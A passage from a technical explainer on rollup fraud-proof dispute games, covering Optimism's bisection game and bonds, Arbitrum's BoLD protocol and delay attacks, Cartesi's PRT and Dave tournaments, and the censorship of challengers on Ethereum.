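During the dispute, the thief commits to the correct machine states up to the rare instruction, the state the contract wrongly computes after it, and invented states for the rest. An honest challenger compares these with the states from its own emulator and narrows the disagreement to the rare instruction. The contract executes that instruction and gets 6, so the honest challenger loses and the thief can try to withdraw other people's deposits.

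A difference between Kona and the software that ordinary nodes run would also be dangerous, because the contract would accept Kona's result even if every node had computed a different one.

Optimism also has safeguards outside the game. A result becomes final only 3.5 days after the game ends, and during that time the project's Security Council, acting as *Guardian*, can cancel it. In 2024, Optimism also took over Asterisc, a separate RISC-V machine. It planned to run several proof systems as a committee, so that a bug in one could not decide a dispute by itself.

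### Attack and defend

In the bisection game described earlier, the referee asks both servers for every midpoint. In Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game*, the players take turns, and each reply is a claim about one state. A player who disagrees with a claim *attacks* it with a claim about an earlier state. A player who agrees with the claim, but disputes what the opponent concludes from it, *defends* it with a claim about a later state.

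Suppose server B proposes its false total of 203 for the first eight squares, and server A challenges it:

| Depth | Player | Move | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | Proposes a result | The total after step 8 is 203 |
| 1 | A | Attacks | The total after step 4 is 30 |
| 2 | B | Defends | The total after step 6 is 90 |
| 3 | A | Attacks | The total after step 5 is 55 |

B can now refute A's last claim only by having the contract run a step. Step 5 adds 25 to 30, which gives 55, as A claimed. Step 6 adds 36 to 55, which gives 91, not the 90 that B claimed. Neither step refutes A's last claim, so it stands.

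The contract then works back up to the original claim. A claim fails if any direct reply to it survives. A's claim of 55 survives, so B's claim of 90 fails. That leaves A's claim of 30 without a surviving reply, so it survives too, and B's original claim of 203 fails.

Anyone may reply to any claim, so a real game can branch into a tree with many players. If several replies to a false claim survive, the bond on that claim goes to the player whose reply concerns the earliest state.

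### Blocks first, then instructions

On OP Mainnet, the claims down to depth 30 concern the rollup's state after particular blocks. Every node already has these states, so this part of the search requires little computing. Thirty halvings can search about a billion blocks, or 68 years' worth at one every two seconds. Real disputes cover far fewer blocks, because each game starts from a state the contract has already accepted.

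When the players have narrowed the dispute to one block, they run the program in Cannon. The claim at depth 31 commits to the entire run, and the remaining 42 levels search through its instructions. These levels can cover 4.4 trillion instructions, about 160 times as many as in Base's benchmark.

The deepest claims, at depth 73, always come from the challengers' side, because the proposer's claim is at depth 0 and the sides alternate. If a challenger's last claim is false, a defender can refute it by having the contract run the instruction. If the claim is true, running the instruction cannot refute it, and it wins when the defenders' time runs out. A false proposal can therefore lose without the contract successfully executing any instruction. But if the contract were unable to execute some instruction, a false challenge that ended at that instruction could defeat a correct proposal, because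 defenders could not refute it.

### Inherited clocks

Each side has a 3.5-day clock, which runs only while that side has to move. A new claim continues the clock of the claim two moves earlier, which someone on the same side made, but not necessarily the same person. An honest player may therefore inherit a clock that a dishonest one has nearly used up.

This can happen when a dishonest player replies to himself. Alice proposes a correct result, and Bob wrongly attacks it. Alice replies by defending, and Bob then attacks his own claim. If Alice ignores this second attack, Bob gets his own bond back, because the attack survives and concerns an earlier state than her reply. Alice's proposal still wins, but she earns nothing for refuting Bob. To collect his bond, she must also refute his second attack, and her reply to it continues the clock of his first attack.

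The contract therefore guarantees a minimum time for each reply. According to Optimism's *Fault proofs reference*, the minimum is normally three hours. It is six hours when the next claim opens the search through the instructions, because the player must first run the program in Cannon. It is 27 hours before the final step, which leaves a day for disputes over a large preimage.

If nobody disputes a proposal, its clock runs out after 3.5 days and the result becomes final 3.5 days later, so the process usually takes a week. L2BEAT, a group that monitors rollups, calculates on its *OP Mainnet* page that extensions can add as much as 10 days and 3 hours in a game played to full depth. With both clocks and the final wait included, a proposal could take 20 days and 15 hours. Users do not have to wait for it, because they can withdraw using a later proposal that the contract has confirmed.

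### What a full game costs

The first bond is 0.08 ETH, and the bond at each level is 1.09493 times the one above it. Optimism's *Bond Incentives* derives these figures from the cost of replying. The bond at depth 0 pays for 400,000 gas, about twice what a first reply uses. The bond at depth 73 pays for 300 million gas, about twice the cost of uploading the largest possible preimage. This is a 750-fold increase over 73 levels, so the factor per level is 750^(1/73).

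The formula assumes a fixed gas price of 200 gwei, or 200 billionths of an ether, which gives bonds of 0.08 ETH at the top and 60 ETH at the bottom. If gas became much more expensive, a bond might no longer cover the cost of refuting the claim it backs, and the Guardian would have to switch to a game with higher bonds.

Let *r* be the factor 1.09493. The bonds for a full game add up to

*S* = 0.08 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*⁷³).

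Multiplying both sides by *r* shifts every term one place along, so subtracting *S* from *rS* leaves only the two ends:

*S* × (*r* − 1) = 0.08 × (*r*⁷⁴ − 1).

Since *r*⁷³ is 750, *r*⁷⁴ is about 821.2. The total is therefore 0.08 × 820.2/0.09493, or about 691 ETH. Most of this comes from the last levels:

| Depth | Bond at this depth (ETH) | Total so far (ETH) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 1.2 | 13 |
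| 50 | 7.5 | 85 |
| 60 | 18.5 | 212 |
| 73 | 60 | 691 |

The two sides post about 13 ETH in bonds during the search over blocks, less than 2% of the total. The last four bonds add up to about 210 ETH.

Over a full game, challengers post about 361 ETH in bonds and defenders about 330 ETH, because each challenger bond is one level deeper than the claim it answers. An honest challenger who pays for its whole side and wins gets its 361 ETH back, plus the defenders' 330 ETH. But it must post each bond before its clock runs out, unless someone else posts it. An attacker who opens many disputes at once could exhaust the challenger's funds, a danger that Cartesi's tournaments are designed to reduce.

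### The upgrade of September 2026

Until 24 September 2026, a proposer on OP Mainnet claimed an *output root*, which commits to the state of one chain at a given block number. Proposers now claim a *super root*, which can commit to the states of several chains at a given timestamp. It uses a timestamp because block numbers differ from chain to chain.

The new format prepares for chains that exchange messages directly. Such a message is valid on the receiving chain only if the other chain sent it, so a dispute over it has to cover both chains. Optimism's *Upgrade 20* does not enable these exchanges yet, and each super root still contains the state of only one chain.

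OP Mainnet already used Kona before the upgrade and switched to a variant that can handle several chains. An older program, built from Optimism's Go node software, had done the same job in earlier games. The depths, the 3.5-day clock and the first bond did not change.

The upgrade also removed a separate challenge for wrong block numbers. Previously, if a proposer attached the wrong block number to a state, a challenger had to prove the error by submitting the block's header. Now the program checks the timestamp during its ordinary run, so players can dispute a wrong timestamp like any other false result.

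The upgrade also simplified the game that Optimism keeps for emergencies. The previous version allowed only one approved proposer and one approved challenger. The new one has an approved proposer but no challenger, bond, clock or machine. If Optimism fell back on it, the contract would have no dispute to referee, and the Guardian would have to cancel false claims itself.

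## Arbitrum: delay attacks and the BoLD protocol

OP Mainnet lets anyone open a dispute with a bond of less than 0.1 ETH. Arbitrum let only approved validators post or dispute claims until it launched a new dispute protocol, BoLD, in February 2025. An honest validator could win any dispute under the old rules, so the main worry was delay rather than theft. A few dishonest validators could have delayed everyone's withdrawals for months.

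### Named managers in 2018

*Arbitrum* (Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which the creator of a smart contract also names its *managers*, who run it outside the blockchain. If all the managers sign a new state, the blockchain accepts it at once. Otherwise, one manager can post a claim with a deposit, and any other manager can dispute it by also making a deposit. The two then play a bisection game. The winner receives half of the loser's deposit, and the miners receive the other half.

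Kalodner and colleagues preferred named managers because they doubted that Truebit's approach of paying anonymous verifiers would work. If the reward per name halves with each extra name, a verifier gains nothing from a second name in a single job, but it can gain from one when jobs repeat. Suppose checking costs $1 and each of *m* names receives $4.50/2^*m*. Two verifiers with one name each make a profit of 12.5 cents apiece. A lone verifier with two names makes $1.25, and a newcomer would receive only 56 cents, less than the cost of checking. The lone verifier therefore has reason to keep its second name, because dropping it would make it profitable for the newcomer to join. Kalodner and colleagues proved that every reward rule that discourages extra names in a single round allows an equilibrium of this kind when the rounds repeat.

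In the original Arbitrum design, a disputed claim never took effect, even if the party who posted it won the dispute. This prevented a cheat from getting a false claim accepted by challenging it under another name and losing on purpose. The designers acknowledged that a malicious manager could still delay a contract by one dispute at the cost of half a deposit. That delay was tolerable for a contract with a handful of managers, but in a rollup one claim covers all users' money, and a dispute over it delays every pending withdrawal.

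### Ten bonds for twenty weeks

*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules of the rollup that Arbitrum deployed in 2020. Validators put a bond on the claim they believed, and those who backed different claims faced each other in one-against-one disputes. Each validator could be in only one dispute at a time, and the loser was eliminated. The process ended when all the remaining validators backed the same claim. Each side in a dispute had a clock of one challenge period, about a week, so a dispute could last about two weeks if both used all their time.

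An attacker with *N* validators could exploit this by putting one of them on a false claim and the other *N* − 1 on the correct one. The validator with the false claim plays the attacker's other validators first, and each of them plays as slowly as possible and loses on purpose. Honest validators have to wait until these games end. The first honest validator to get a turn wins, but by then the attacker has caused a delay of about 2*N* challenge periods. The attack works if the attacker can influence the order of transactions on Ethereum, as Alvarez and colleagues assume.

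| Attacker's validators | Bonds lost | Delay with one-week clocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 weeks |
| 2 | 2 | 4 weeks |
| 5 | 5 | 10 weeks |
| 10 | 10 | 20 weeks |
| 26 | 26 | 1 year |

This is a *delay attack*. Arbitrum estimated in October 2024 that its main rollup, Arbitrum One, held about $3.4 billion in assets from Ethereum. At 5% annual interest, a one-week delay would cost the owners about $3.27 million if they all wanted to withdraw, and a twenty-week delay would cost them $65 million. With bonds of $100,000 each, the attacker would pay $1 million to cause that loss.

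Letting everyone play at once would have ended the process within two challenge periods, but ten honest validators facing a hundred dishonest ones would have had to play 1,000 disputes. Each honest validator would also have needed its own bond on the correct claim, because it could not know whether the others backing that claim would defend it or lose on purpose.

Arbitrum instead limited the number of possible attackers by admitting only approved validators. The list contained more than ten parties with well-known reputations, according to Alvarez and colleagues. Users depended on at least one of them being honest. Arbitrum acknowledged before the change that if all of them colluded to confirm a false state, nobody else could challenge it, and users would have to rely on the Security Council to step in.

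### Committing to the whole history

The attack worked because a validator could back the correct result and still defend it badly. In the sum-of-squares example, a validator who commits only to the correct final total of 204 can still give a false total for step 4.

BoLD, short for Bounded Liquidity Delay, removes that freedom. Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum, designed it so that participants use a Merkle tree to commit at the start to a history of every state in the computation. To split a history in half, a participant submits one commitment for each half, and the contract checks that the two hash to the original commitment. Only one pair will pass this check, unless someone can find a hash collision. The first commitment therefore determines every later move, so nobody can commit to a correct history and then lose on purpose.

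All honest participants would make the same moves, so it doesn't matter which of them makes the next one. If Alice posts the correct history and then goes offline, Charlie can continue from where she stopped without knowing or trusting her. He doesn't need a second bond on the same claim. An attacker's validator that backs the correct claim helps the honest side.

### Edges, rivals and timers

Arbitrum's *BoLD*, a technical guide to the protocol, calls a claim about one stretch of the history an *edge*. An edge contains one commitment to all the states before the stretch and another to the states within it. Two edges are *rivals* if they cover the same stretch and have the same commitment to the earlier states, but different commitments to the states within the stretch. Anyone can bisect an edge that has a rival.

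When two rival edges have both been split, exactly one pair of their halves is in dispute. If the first halves differ, they are rivals, and the second halves are not, because they follow different histories. If the first halves match, the contract treats them as a single edge, and the second halves are rivals. The dispute therefore narrows as in an ordinary bisection game, but no edge belongs to a particular player.

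Each edge has a timer that runs only while it has no rival. An edge's total is its own time plus the smaller of the totals of its two halves:

total(edge) = own time + min(total(first half), total(second half)).

An edge that nobody has bisected has a total equal to its own time. A single step that someone has proved on Ethereum has an infinite total. A claim wins when the total of its top edge, which covers the whole history, reaches one challenge period, currently 6.4 days on Arbitrum One.

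In the sum of the first eight squares, server B adds 35 instead of 36 at step 6 and ends with 203. Suppose that server A always replies immediately:

| Day | Moves | Effect on A's edges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A posts its history | The timer for steps 1–8 starts |
| 2 | B posts a rival history, and A bisects its own | Steps 1–8 stop at 2 days; timers start for steps 1–4 and 5–8 |
| 3 | B bisects, and A bisects steps 5–8 | Steps 1–4 match and keep running; steps 5–8 stop at 1 day |
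| 5 | B bisects steps 5–8, and A bisects steps 5–6 | Steps 5–6 stop at 2 days; steps 7–8 keep running |
| 6 | B bisects steps 5–6, and A proves step 6 | Step 5 matches and keeps running; step 6 now has an infinite total |

On day 6.4, step 5 has run for 1.4 days, so the total for steps 5–6 is 2 + 1.4 = 3.4 days. Steps 7–8 have also run for 3.4 days, so the total for steps 5–8 is 1 + 3.4 = 4.4 days. Steps 1–4 have also run for 4.4 days, so the top edge has 2 + 4.4 = 6.4 days, and A's claim wins.

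B's top edge still has a total of zero. It had a rival from the moment B posted it, and so did each of B's edges on the way down to step 6. B's edge for steps 7–8 has no rival, but its time doesn't help, because only the smaller total counts.

If A had taken a day to make its first reply, its claim would have won a day later. The proof of step 6 did not end the dispute, since A's other edges still had to accumulate enough time. The contract doesn't update these time totals continuously, because that would cost too much gas. Participants submit updates when they are ready to confirm a claim, starting with the smallest edges and working upwards.

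### Why the delay has a limit

Let *T* be the total time an edge needs to win, *C* the longest time an attacker can keep honest transactions off Ethereum over the whole dispute, and *D* the ordinary delay in processing a full series of honest moves, from the top edge to the last proof. Alvarez and colleagues prove that if *T* is greater than *C* + *D*, the correct claim wins within *T* + *C* + *D*, which is less than 2*T*, no matter how many false claims the attacker posts.

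The first half of the proof follows any path from the correct top edge down to one of the smallest edges created below it. At each moment before the path has accumulated time *T*, one of three things is happening:

- a timer on the path is running;
- an honest move is on its way to Ethereum, which takes at most *D* altogether because the path has a limited number of levels;
- the attacker is blocking honest moves, which can last at most *C*.

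After *T* + *C* + *D*, the timers on every such path have therefore run for at least *T*. The top edge's total is the time on its slowest path, so the correct claim has enough time to win.

The second half shows that a false claim cannot have won first. From the false claim's top edge, there is always a path down through edges that each have a correct rival. At most one timer on these two opposing paths can run at any moment, so their times add up to no more than the time that has passed. The correct path has accumulated at least *T*, which leaves at most *C* + *D* for the false one. This is less than the *T* needed to win, and the false path cannot win by proof either, because a false step has no valid proof. With a challenge period of 6.4 days, the dispute is over within 12.8 days.

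The theorem assumes that hash collisions are infeasible, that the contract checks single steps correctly, and that Ethereum executes transactions correctly and eventually includes them all, though the attacker may choose their order. Alvarez and colleagues put *C* at about a week and *D* at several hours. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), rollup designers chose windows of about a week because they feared an attacker with enough of Ethereum's stake to decide which blocks to accept.

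The theorem also assumes that an honest participant responds to every false claim and can pay for the necessary gas, bonds and computing. The model sets no limit on how many moves Ethereum can process at once, so it does not cover an attack large enough to fill Ethereum's blocks. It also does not cover an honest participant who runs out of money, so the size of the bonds matters.

### Three levels of detail

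Committing to every state takes a lot of work. One Arbitrum block can involve up to 2⁴² machine instructions, and at 32 bytes per hash, the hashes of the states after each of them would take up about 141 terabytes. BoLD therefore splits the search into three levels. Each has its own bond:

| Level | What the history contains | Maximum length | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | The hash of each block | 2²⁶, or 67 million | 3,600 ETH |
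| Big steps | The machine's state after every 2²³ instructions | 2¹⁹, or 524,288 | 555 ETH |
| Small steps | The machine's state after each instruction | 2²³, or 8.4 million | 79 ETH |

Participants first narrow the dispute to one block, then post histories of its big steps. After narrowing it to one big step, they post histories of its instructions. Full-length histories, one from each level, contain only about 76 million hashes in total.

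A block's hash fixes the result of executing the block but not the intermediate states, so an attacker can post a false history of the big steps that ends in the correct state. If BoLD also used the smallest total when passing from one level to the next, this false history would lower the total of the correct edge above it. BoLD instead uses the largest total among the competing histories there, so the honest side needs to defend only the correct one.

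Because one block can have many false histories, each new history at the lower levels requires a bond, while bisecting an existing one requires only gas. Time carries over from one level to the next, so adding levels does not extend the limit of two challenge periods.

### Who gets the bonds

The 3,600 ETH bond covers a proposer's successive claims, and the proposer can withdraw it after the contract confirms the latest one. Arbitrum based the bond's size on the cost of delay. At the October 2024 ETH price, the bond was worth about $9.2 million, almost three times the estimated $3.27 million loss from a week's delay.

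The contract automatically returns the winning side's bonds and sends the losing side's bonds to an address controlled by the ArbitrumDAO, which governs Arbitrum. Defenders who posted bonds at the two lower levels share a reward of 1% of the confiscated money. If an attacker loses one bond at each level, 4,234 ETH in all, the reward is about 42 ETH. The Arbitrum Foundation calculates the shares, and the DAO votes on the payment. Recipients must pass an identity check. The foundation also promises to refund the defenders' gas fees.

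Arbitrum keeps the reward small so that honest participants don't waste money competing to make each move first. A larger reward would also let attackers recover more of their bonds by challenging themselves, much as in the schemes that Lee, Nguyen and Lee analyzed. Checking claims still earns nothing when there is no dispute, although Arbitrum proposes paying the active proposer about what it would earn by staking the same amount on Ethereum, which was then roughly 3% to 4% a year, or 108 to 144 ETH.

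According to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*, a disputed claim takes at most two challenge periods, plus two days in which the Security Council can intervene and a little time for computation. The total is slightly more than 14.8 days.

### The griefing ratio

The *griefing ratio* is the amount an attacker loses divided by the amount defenders have to put up. Suppose the correct claim already has its bond, as it should in normal operation. Each false claim then costs the attacker 3,600 ETH and can force the defenders to post one big-step bond, even if the attacker does nothing more:

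3,600 / 555 ≈ 6.49.

If the attacker continues to the last level, the ratio is 4,234 / (555 + 79), or about 6.68. Arbitrum's figure is 6.46, slightly lower because it includes gas at 500 gwei.

The ratio is worse for the defenders if nobody has yet posted the correct claim, because they must then raise another 3,600 ETH. The table assumes that the attacker posts no bonds at the lower levels and leaves out gas:

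| False claims | Attacker loses (ETH) | Defenders put up (ETH) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 4,155 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 36,000 | 9,150 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 360,000 | 59,100 | 6.1 |

Only the defenders get their money back. Locking up 555 ETH for 12.8 days costs them about 1 ETH in interest at 5% a year, so a false claim is a very expensive way to inflict a loss on them. The ratio is more useful for judging a *resource exhaustion attack*, in which the attacker tries to open more disputes than the defenders can fund. In the second row, an attacker with 36,000 ETH can win against defenders who cannot raise 9,150 ETH in time, and could then take everything in the rollup.

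A higher ratio requires larger bonds. For a ratio of ten, each level's bond must be about ten times the one below it, so a small-step bond of 79 ETH would require a bond of 7,900 ETH on each claim two levels up. Arbitrum calculates that a ratio of 1,000 would require a bond of a million ETH. Cartesi's Dave protocol uses small bonds, but its delays grow, though slowly, with the number of false claims, according to *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*.

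### Who can afford to take part

Proposing a claim under BoLD requires a bond of 3,600 ETH, which few people can afford. Arbitrum acknowledges the objection that BoLD seems to replace a list of approved validators with a list of rich ones. Offchain Labs replies that the rollup needs only one honest proposer, and that delaying everyone's withdrawals ought to be expensive. Anyone can still run a node that checks claims and raises an alarm, without posting a bond.

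People can also pool their money to fund a bond. Anyone can create a contract that collects deposits of any size for a particular claim, and depositors can check the claim on their own nodes first. Once the contract has collected the full bond, anyone can have it post the claim. Depositors don't have to trust each other, and they can withdraw their money after the claim wins. Pools can also fund the bonds at the lower levels.

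This answers the objection in principle, but a pool has to fill quickly in an emergency. If a false claim appears and no correct one has a bond, defenders have 6.4 days to raise 3,600 ETH. With an average deposit of 10 ETH, 360 people would have to notice the problem, be convinced that the pool's claim is correct and send their money in time. A few large holders could raise the bond more easily, so ordinary users may depend on them for bonds as well as for checking. To make such an emergency less likely, Offchain Labs expects the Arbitrum Foundation to run its own proposer, with a bond from the foundation or the DAO.

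## Cartesi's tournaments: small bonds against many false identities

BoLD's 3,600 ETH bond keeps out many attackers, but also most honest people. Cartesi, which runs Linux software on rollups, set out to make small bonds safe. With small bonds, an attacker can enter a dispute under thousands of names, each with a different false claim, and the honest party has to outlast them all.

### Running out of time or money

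When many servers disagree, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum let the referee run the disputes one after another or all at once. Suppose an attacker posts 1,000 false claims and each dispute takes a week. Running the disputes one after another would take 19 years. The referee could finish in about a week by running them all at once, but the honest party would then need enough money and computing power for 1,000 simultaneous disputes. If it has enough for only 999, one false claim goes unanswered and may win.

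Delay attacks therefore make users wait, while resource exhaustion attacks can make them lose everything they have deposited. An attacker with many identities may win by outspending a single honest challenger, although designers originally expected one to be enough to protect a rollup, as Donno (2024) recalls in *Fraud proofs war*. The honest-server assumption must therefore include that the server has enough money to see every dispute through.

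### How one attacker's identities work together

An attacker can also use one identity to refute another. On OP Mainnet, according to Optimism, the whole bond on a defeated claim goes to the player who countered it, so an attacker can get its bond back by refuting its own claim. According to *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025), if the winner receives a fraction α of the loser's bond *D*, a proposer who loses to its own second identity loses only (1 − α)*D*. When α is 1, the attacker pays only for gas and for having its money locked up. On Arbitrum, where α is normally 1%, the same trick costs 99% of the bond.

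Delphi Digital's *Dispute Resolution Comparison for Optimistic Rollups (ARDC Research Deliverable)* describes such self-disputes as an effectively free way to cause delay. The damage on OP Mainnet is limited because users can withdraw using a later proposal, so the attacker would have to keep disputing new ones.

An attacker can also use a false identity to join the honest side and then act against it. In March 2024, BoLD's developers found that this attack worked against the dispute system Optimism was then testing. An attacker could build on an honest player's claim, inherit almost enough time from it to win, and declare victory before anyone could respond. According to Offchain Labs' *Security Disclosure*, this could have forced the system to accept a fraudulent history. Optimism changed its timers before the developers disclosed the flaw publicly.

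### A knockout tournament

In a knockout tournament, false claims eliminate each other. Ten rounds reduce 1,024 claims to one, and the honest party plays only ten matches.

Nehab and Teixeira explain why this fails if each claim contains only a final result. Several participants may enter the same correct result, and some of them may be dishonest. If a dishonest one represents the group in a match, it can give false intermediate states and lose on purpose. If they all enter separately, two of them may be matched with no disagreement to settle.

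*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (PRT) prevents this by making participants commit to the whole history at the start, as BoLD later did. Everyone who commits to the same history belongs to one team, and any member can make the team's next move.

The contract pairs the teams in a bracket, and each match is a bisection game between two histories. With *p* claims, the honest team plays about log₂(*p*) matches:

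| Claims | Disputes if held one after another | Honest team's matches in PRT |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 20 |

If each claim requires a bond, the attacker's cost grows with the number of claims. The honest team's cost grows only with the logarithm of that number, because doubling the number of claims adds just one match for the honest team.

Nehab and Teixeira tested a prototype in which one honest machine faced 300 dishonest ones. The computation calculated electricity bills for 100 households and took about 10 billion instructions. Some dishonest machines altered the meter readings, and others altered the bills. The honest machine won in 128 minutes, with all participants sharing one 48-core computer. The referee was an ordinary server, so the test measured the computing work but not the delays of a real blockchain.

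Like BoLD, the prototype searched in levels. It first recorded a hash every 2²⁴ instructions, then added detail in three further stages. Teams that agree on a coarse history can still disagree on the details, so each match can lead to a smaller tournament, which adds delay.

PRT has been live on Ethereum since June 2025, in a rollup whose deposits are a bounty for anyone who can break it. The first bounty was $1,000, according to Cartesi (2025). L2BEAT's *Cartesi PRT Honeypot v2* lists the current version's bond as about 0.232 ETH.

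### How Dave shortens the wait

An attacker can slow PRT down by not moving. The contract cannot distinguish a silent attacker from an honest participant whose transactions someone is keeping off Ethereum. It therefore gives each team time for its moves plus a week in every match, because designers expect such censorship to last a week at most. The attacker's identities can play each other in every round and let the time run out, so twenty rounds take twenty weeks.

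Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *Dave*, allow for that week of censorship only once in the whole dispute. Each team has nine hours per match, one for its moves and eight to spare. A team that misses its deadline gets a strike but stays in the tournament. The attacker has to use at least eight hours of its week of censorship to make the honest team miss a deadline. It can do this at most 20 times, and the contract eliminates a team only at its 21st strike.

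The contract sorts teams by number of strikes and divides them in that order into groups of four. Each team plays the other three in its group at the same time, and every team that does not win all its matches gets a strike.

The sorting prevents the attacker from protecting some identities at the expense of others. If the attacker could choose the pairs, half of its identities could keep losing to the other half. After 21 rounds, the losers would be out and the winners would still have no strikes. The attacker could then repeat the process with the winners, and the tournament would take about as long as PRT. In Dave, teams without strikes must play each other. If 1,024 teams start, only 256 have no strikes after one round, 64 after two, and one after five.

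Nehab and colleagues prove that a tournament with *N* claims, groups of *G* and elimination at *K* strikes takes fewer than

13*K* + log_*G*(*N*) + 2√(*K* log_*G*(*N*))

rounds. For about a million claims, with *K* = 21 and *G* = 4, this limit is 312 rounds. At 18 hours each, they would take about 33 weeks.

The designers expect only 47 rounds, or about 35 days, assuming the attacker always protects whichever of its identities have the fewest strikes. An exhaustive search found no strategy that causes a longer delay in tournaments of up to 4,096 claims, but nobody has proved that this holds for larger tournaments.

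Dave also avoids PRT's smaller tournaments by making each step much larger, so that recording a hash after every step is practical. The contract cannot run such a large step, so it checks a validity proof instead. Participants have about an hour to produce this proof. Producing it takes roughly 5,000 times as long as running the step, so a step can contain at most 0.72 seconds of ordinary computing.

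### A million ether against four systems

In *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, the designers compare what an honest party would need against an attacker who burns 1 million ETH:

| System | Bond (ETH) | Honest party's expenses (ETH) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OP Mainnet | 0.08 | 1,000,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD with three levels | 3,600 | 150,000 | 1 week |
| PRT with one level | 1 | 1 | 20 weeks |
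| Dave | 3 | 7 | 3 weeks |

The honest party gets its expenses back if it wins, but must have the money to cover them during the dispute. All the delays are calculated assuming that nobody censors transactions.

On OP Mainnet, the 0.08 ETH is only the opening bond. Every reply needs a larger one, so the honest side has to put up roughly as much as the attacker.

**BoLD.** Dividing 1 million by the griefing ratio of 6.46 that Arbitrum gives yields about 155,000 ETH, which the table rounds to 150,000.

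In Permissionless Refereed Tournaments (PRT), if an attacker posts a million claims with a bond of 1 ETH each, the tournament takes 20 rounds of about a week each. The designers estimate that one match costs the honest party 450,000 gas. At 100 gwei per unit of gas, this is about 0.05 ETH, so 20 matches cost about 1 ETH.

In Dave, the attacker can post about 333,000 claims at 3 ETH each. The honest team plays three matches in each of about 47 rounds, which costs about 7 ETH.

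The three-week delay for Dave is too low for the standard version described above, which would take about five weeks. The three-week figure fits a variant that measures lost time exactly instead of counting strikes and has rounds of 10 hours instead of 18. The designers recommend this variant but have not proved a limit on its delay. If the attacker also uses its full week of censorship, the standard version takes about seven weeks and costs the honest team about 10 ETH.

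### Shoup's reply

Victor Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, a reply on Arbitrum's research forum, objects that this table includes only the three-level version of BoLD. Dave relies on validity proofs to work with one level, and BoLD could do the same.

Shoup estimates the cost of defending single-level BoLD as follows. Let *T* be the attacker's budget, *B* the bond and *P* the cost of answering one false claim. The attacker can post *T*/*B* claims, so the honest party needs at most

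*C* = (*T*/*B*) × *P* + *B*.

A larger bond reduces the number of false claims, but the honest party has to post it too. The total *C* is lowest when its two terms are equal, at *B* = √(*TP*), which gives *C* = 2√(*TP*).

Answering one claim takes 26 bisections at 500,000 gas each, plus 300,000 gas to check a proof, for a total of about 1.3 ETH. Against an attacker with 1 million ETH, the best bond is therefore about 1,150 ETH, and the honest party needs about 2,300 ETH instead of more than 150,000 ETH.

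Nehab and colleagues' paper had included single-level BoLD in a comparison for an attack of 3 million ETH. They gave it a bond of 1,000 ETH and expenses of 3,000 ETH, and Shoup's formula gives the same total of about 4,000 ETH. The two sides therefore agree closely on its cost, and the omission affects only the shorter comparison. But Arbitrum's deployed version has three levels and does not depend on validity proofs.

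Dave remains much cheaper to defend. If the attacker's budget grows a hundredfold, the honest party needs ten times as much money in single-level BoLD, but less than 1 ETH more in Dave.

Single-level BoLD is faster than Dave. Without censorship, even thousands of false claims add only a few hours to the usual week. In Dave, a single false claim can keep the tournament going for 21 rounds. That takes 8.75 days with the variant's 10-hour rounds, 1.75 days longer than the usual week, and 15.75 days with the standard 18-hour rounds.

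### What a delay should cost

Shoup argues that a bond of 3 ETH is too small to discourage this. In April 2025, Arbitrum One's bridge held about 1 million ETH. If all the owners of that ETH wanted to withdraw, a delay of 1.75 days would cost them about 240 ETH at 5% annual interest. In a later comment, Shoup used the actual withdrawal rate of about 270 ETH an hour and calculated a loss of only 1.4 ETH. Withdrawals of 100,000 ETH do occur, however, and delaying one would cost its owner 24 ETH.

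The right bond therefore depends on which of these losses it should cover. Even a bond of 240 ETH would be a fifteenth of BoLD's, but it would exclude many of the people Cartesi wants to admit.

A larger bond also deters an attacker only if the attacker loses it. Nehab and colleagues suggest giving confiscated bonds to whoever defends the honest claim, and in Cartesi's live contracts the winner of the tournament can collect them, according to L2BEAT. An attacker could therefore enter the correct claim along with its false ones and recover much of its money, as on OP Mainnet. The contract would still accept the correct result, but the delay would cost the attacker far less than the bonds it posted. Burning part of each losing bond, as Lee and colleagues propose, would limit how much the attacker could recover.

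### Proving the whole result

Shoup also proposes a hybrid that avoids most of the matches. Arbitrum One posts a result about once an hour, and Shoup estimates that a validity proof for the whole hour would cost at most 0.8 ETH. After about ten false claims, this proof is cheaper than answering each claim individually. With a bond of 0.16 ETH, the honest party needs at most about 1.8 ETH for one disputed result, no matter how many false claims the attacker posts.

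Proving every result, disputed or not, would remove the week-long wait for withdrawals but could cost about $14 million a year. Proving only the disputed ones costs almost nothing in normal operation, but withdrawals still take a week because challengers may need that time to get past censorship.

Coutinho and Teixeira (2025), in *The Interactive Fraud Proof Straw Man*, criticize a related family of systems, in which a challenger refutes a false claim with one validity proof. They point out that an attacker can dispute every open result, and the honest party must then pay for all those proofs before it gets any money back. In their example of BOB, a modest rollup, this comes to about $100,000 a week, and 400 times as much activity would raise it to about $40 million.

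The same objection applies to Shoup's hybrid. If an attacker disputed every hourly result for a week, the honest party would need about 134 ETH for the proofs. Cheaper proofs would reduce this cost, but a busier rollup would need more proofs.

If validity proofs are cheap and reliable, a single disputed result can therefore be settled with small bonds, low expenses and no delay beyond the usual week. To achieve the same during a sustained attack on a busy rollup, someone must also be able to pay for many proofs. Dave needs far less proving and keeps both bonds and expenses low, but its users may have to wait several weeks, and the small bond lets an attacker cause that delay cheaply. BoLD uses no validity proofs, but it offers the shorter delay only to a rollup whose defenders can raise very large sums.

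## The seven-day window: censoring a challenger on Ethereum

A challenger with the data, the money and the correct result still has to get its transactions into Ethereum's blocks. An attacker who keeps those transactions out until the deadline passes can make a false claim final without having to win the dispute.

Ethereum has its own validators, who lock up ether as a *stake* for the right to produce blocks. Every 12 seconds, the protocol picks one of them at random to propose a block, and others vote on which blocks to accept. In *strong censorship*, an attacker controls most of the stake and can vote down any block that contains a challenge, whoever proposed it. In *economic censorship*, the attacker lacks that control and bribes each proposer to leave the challenge out.

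### Six days to fork and one day to play

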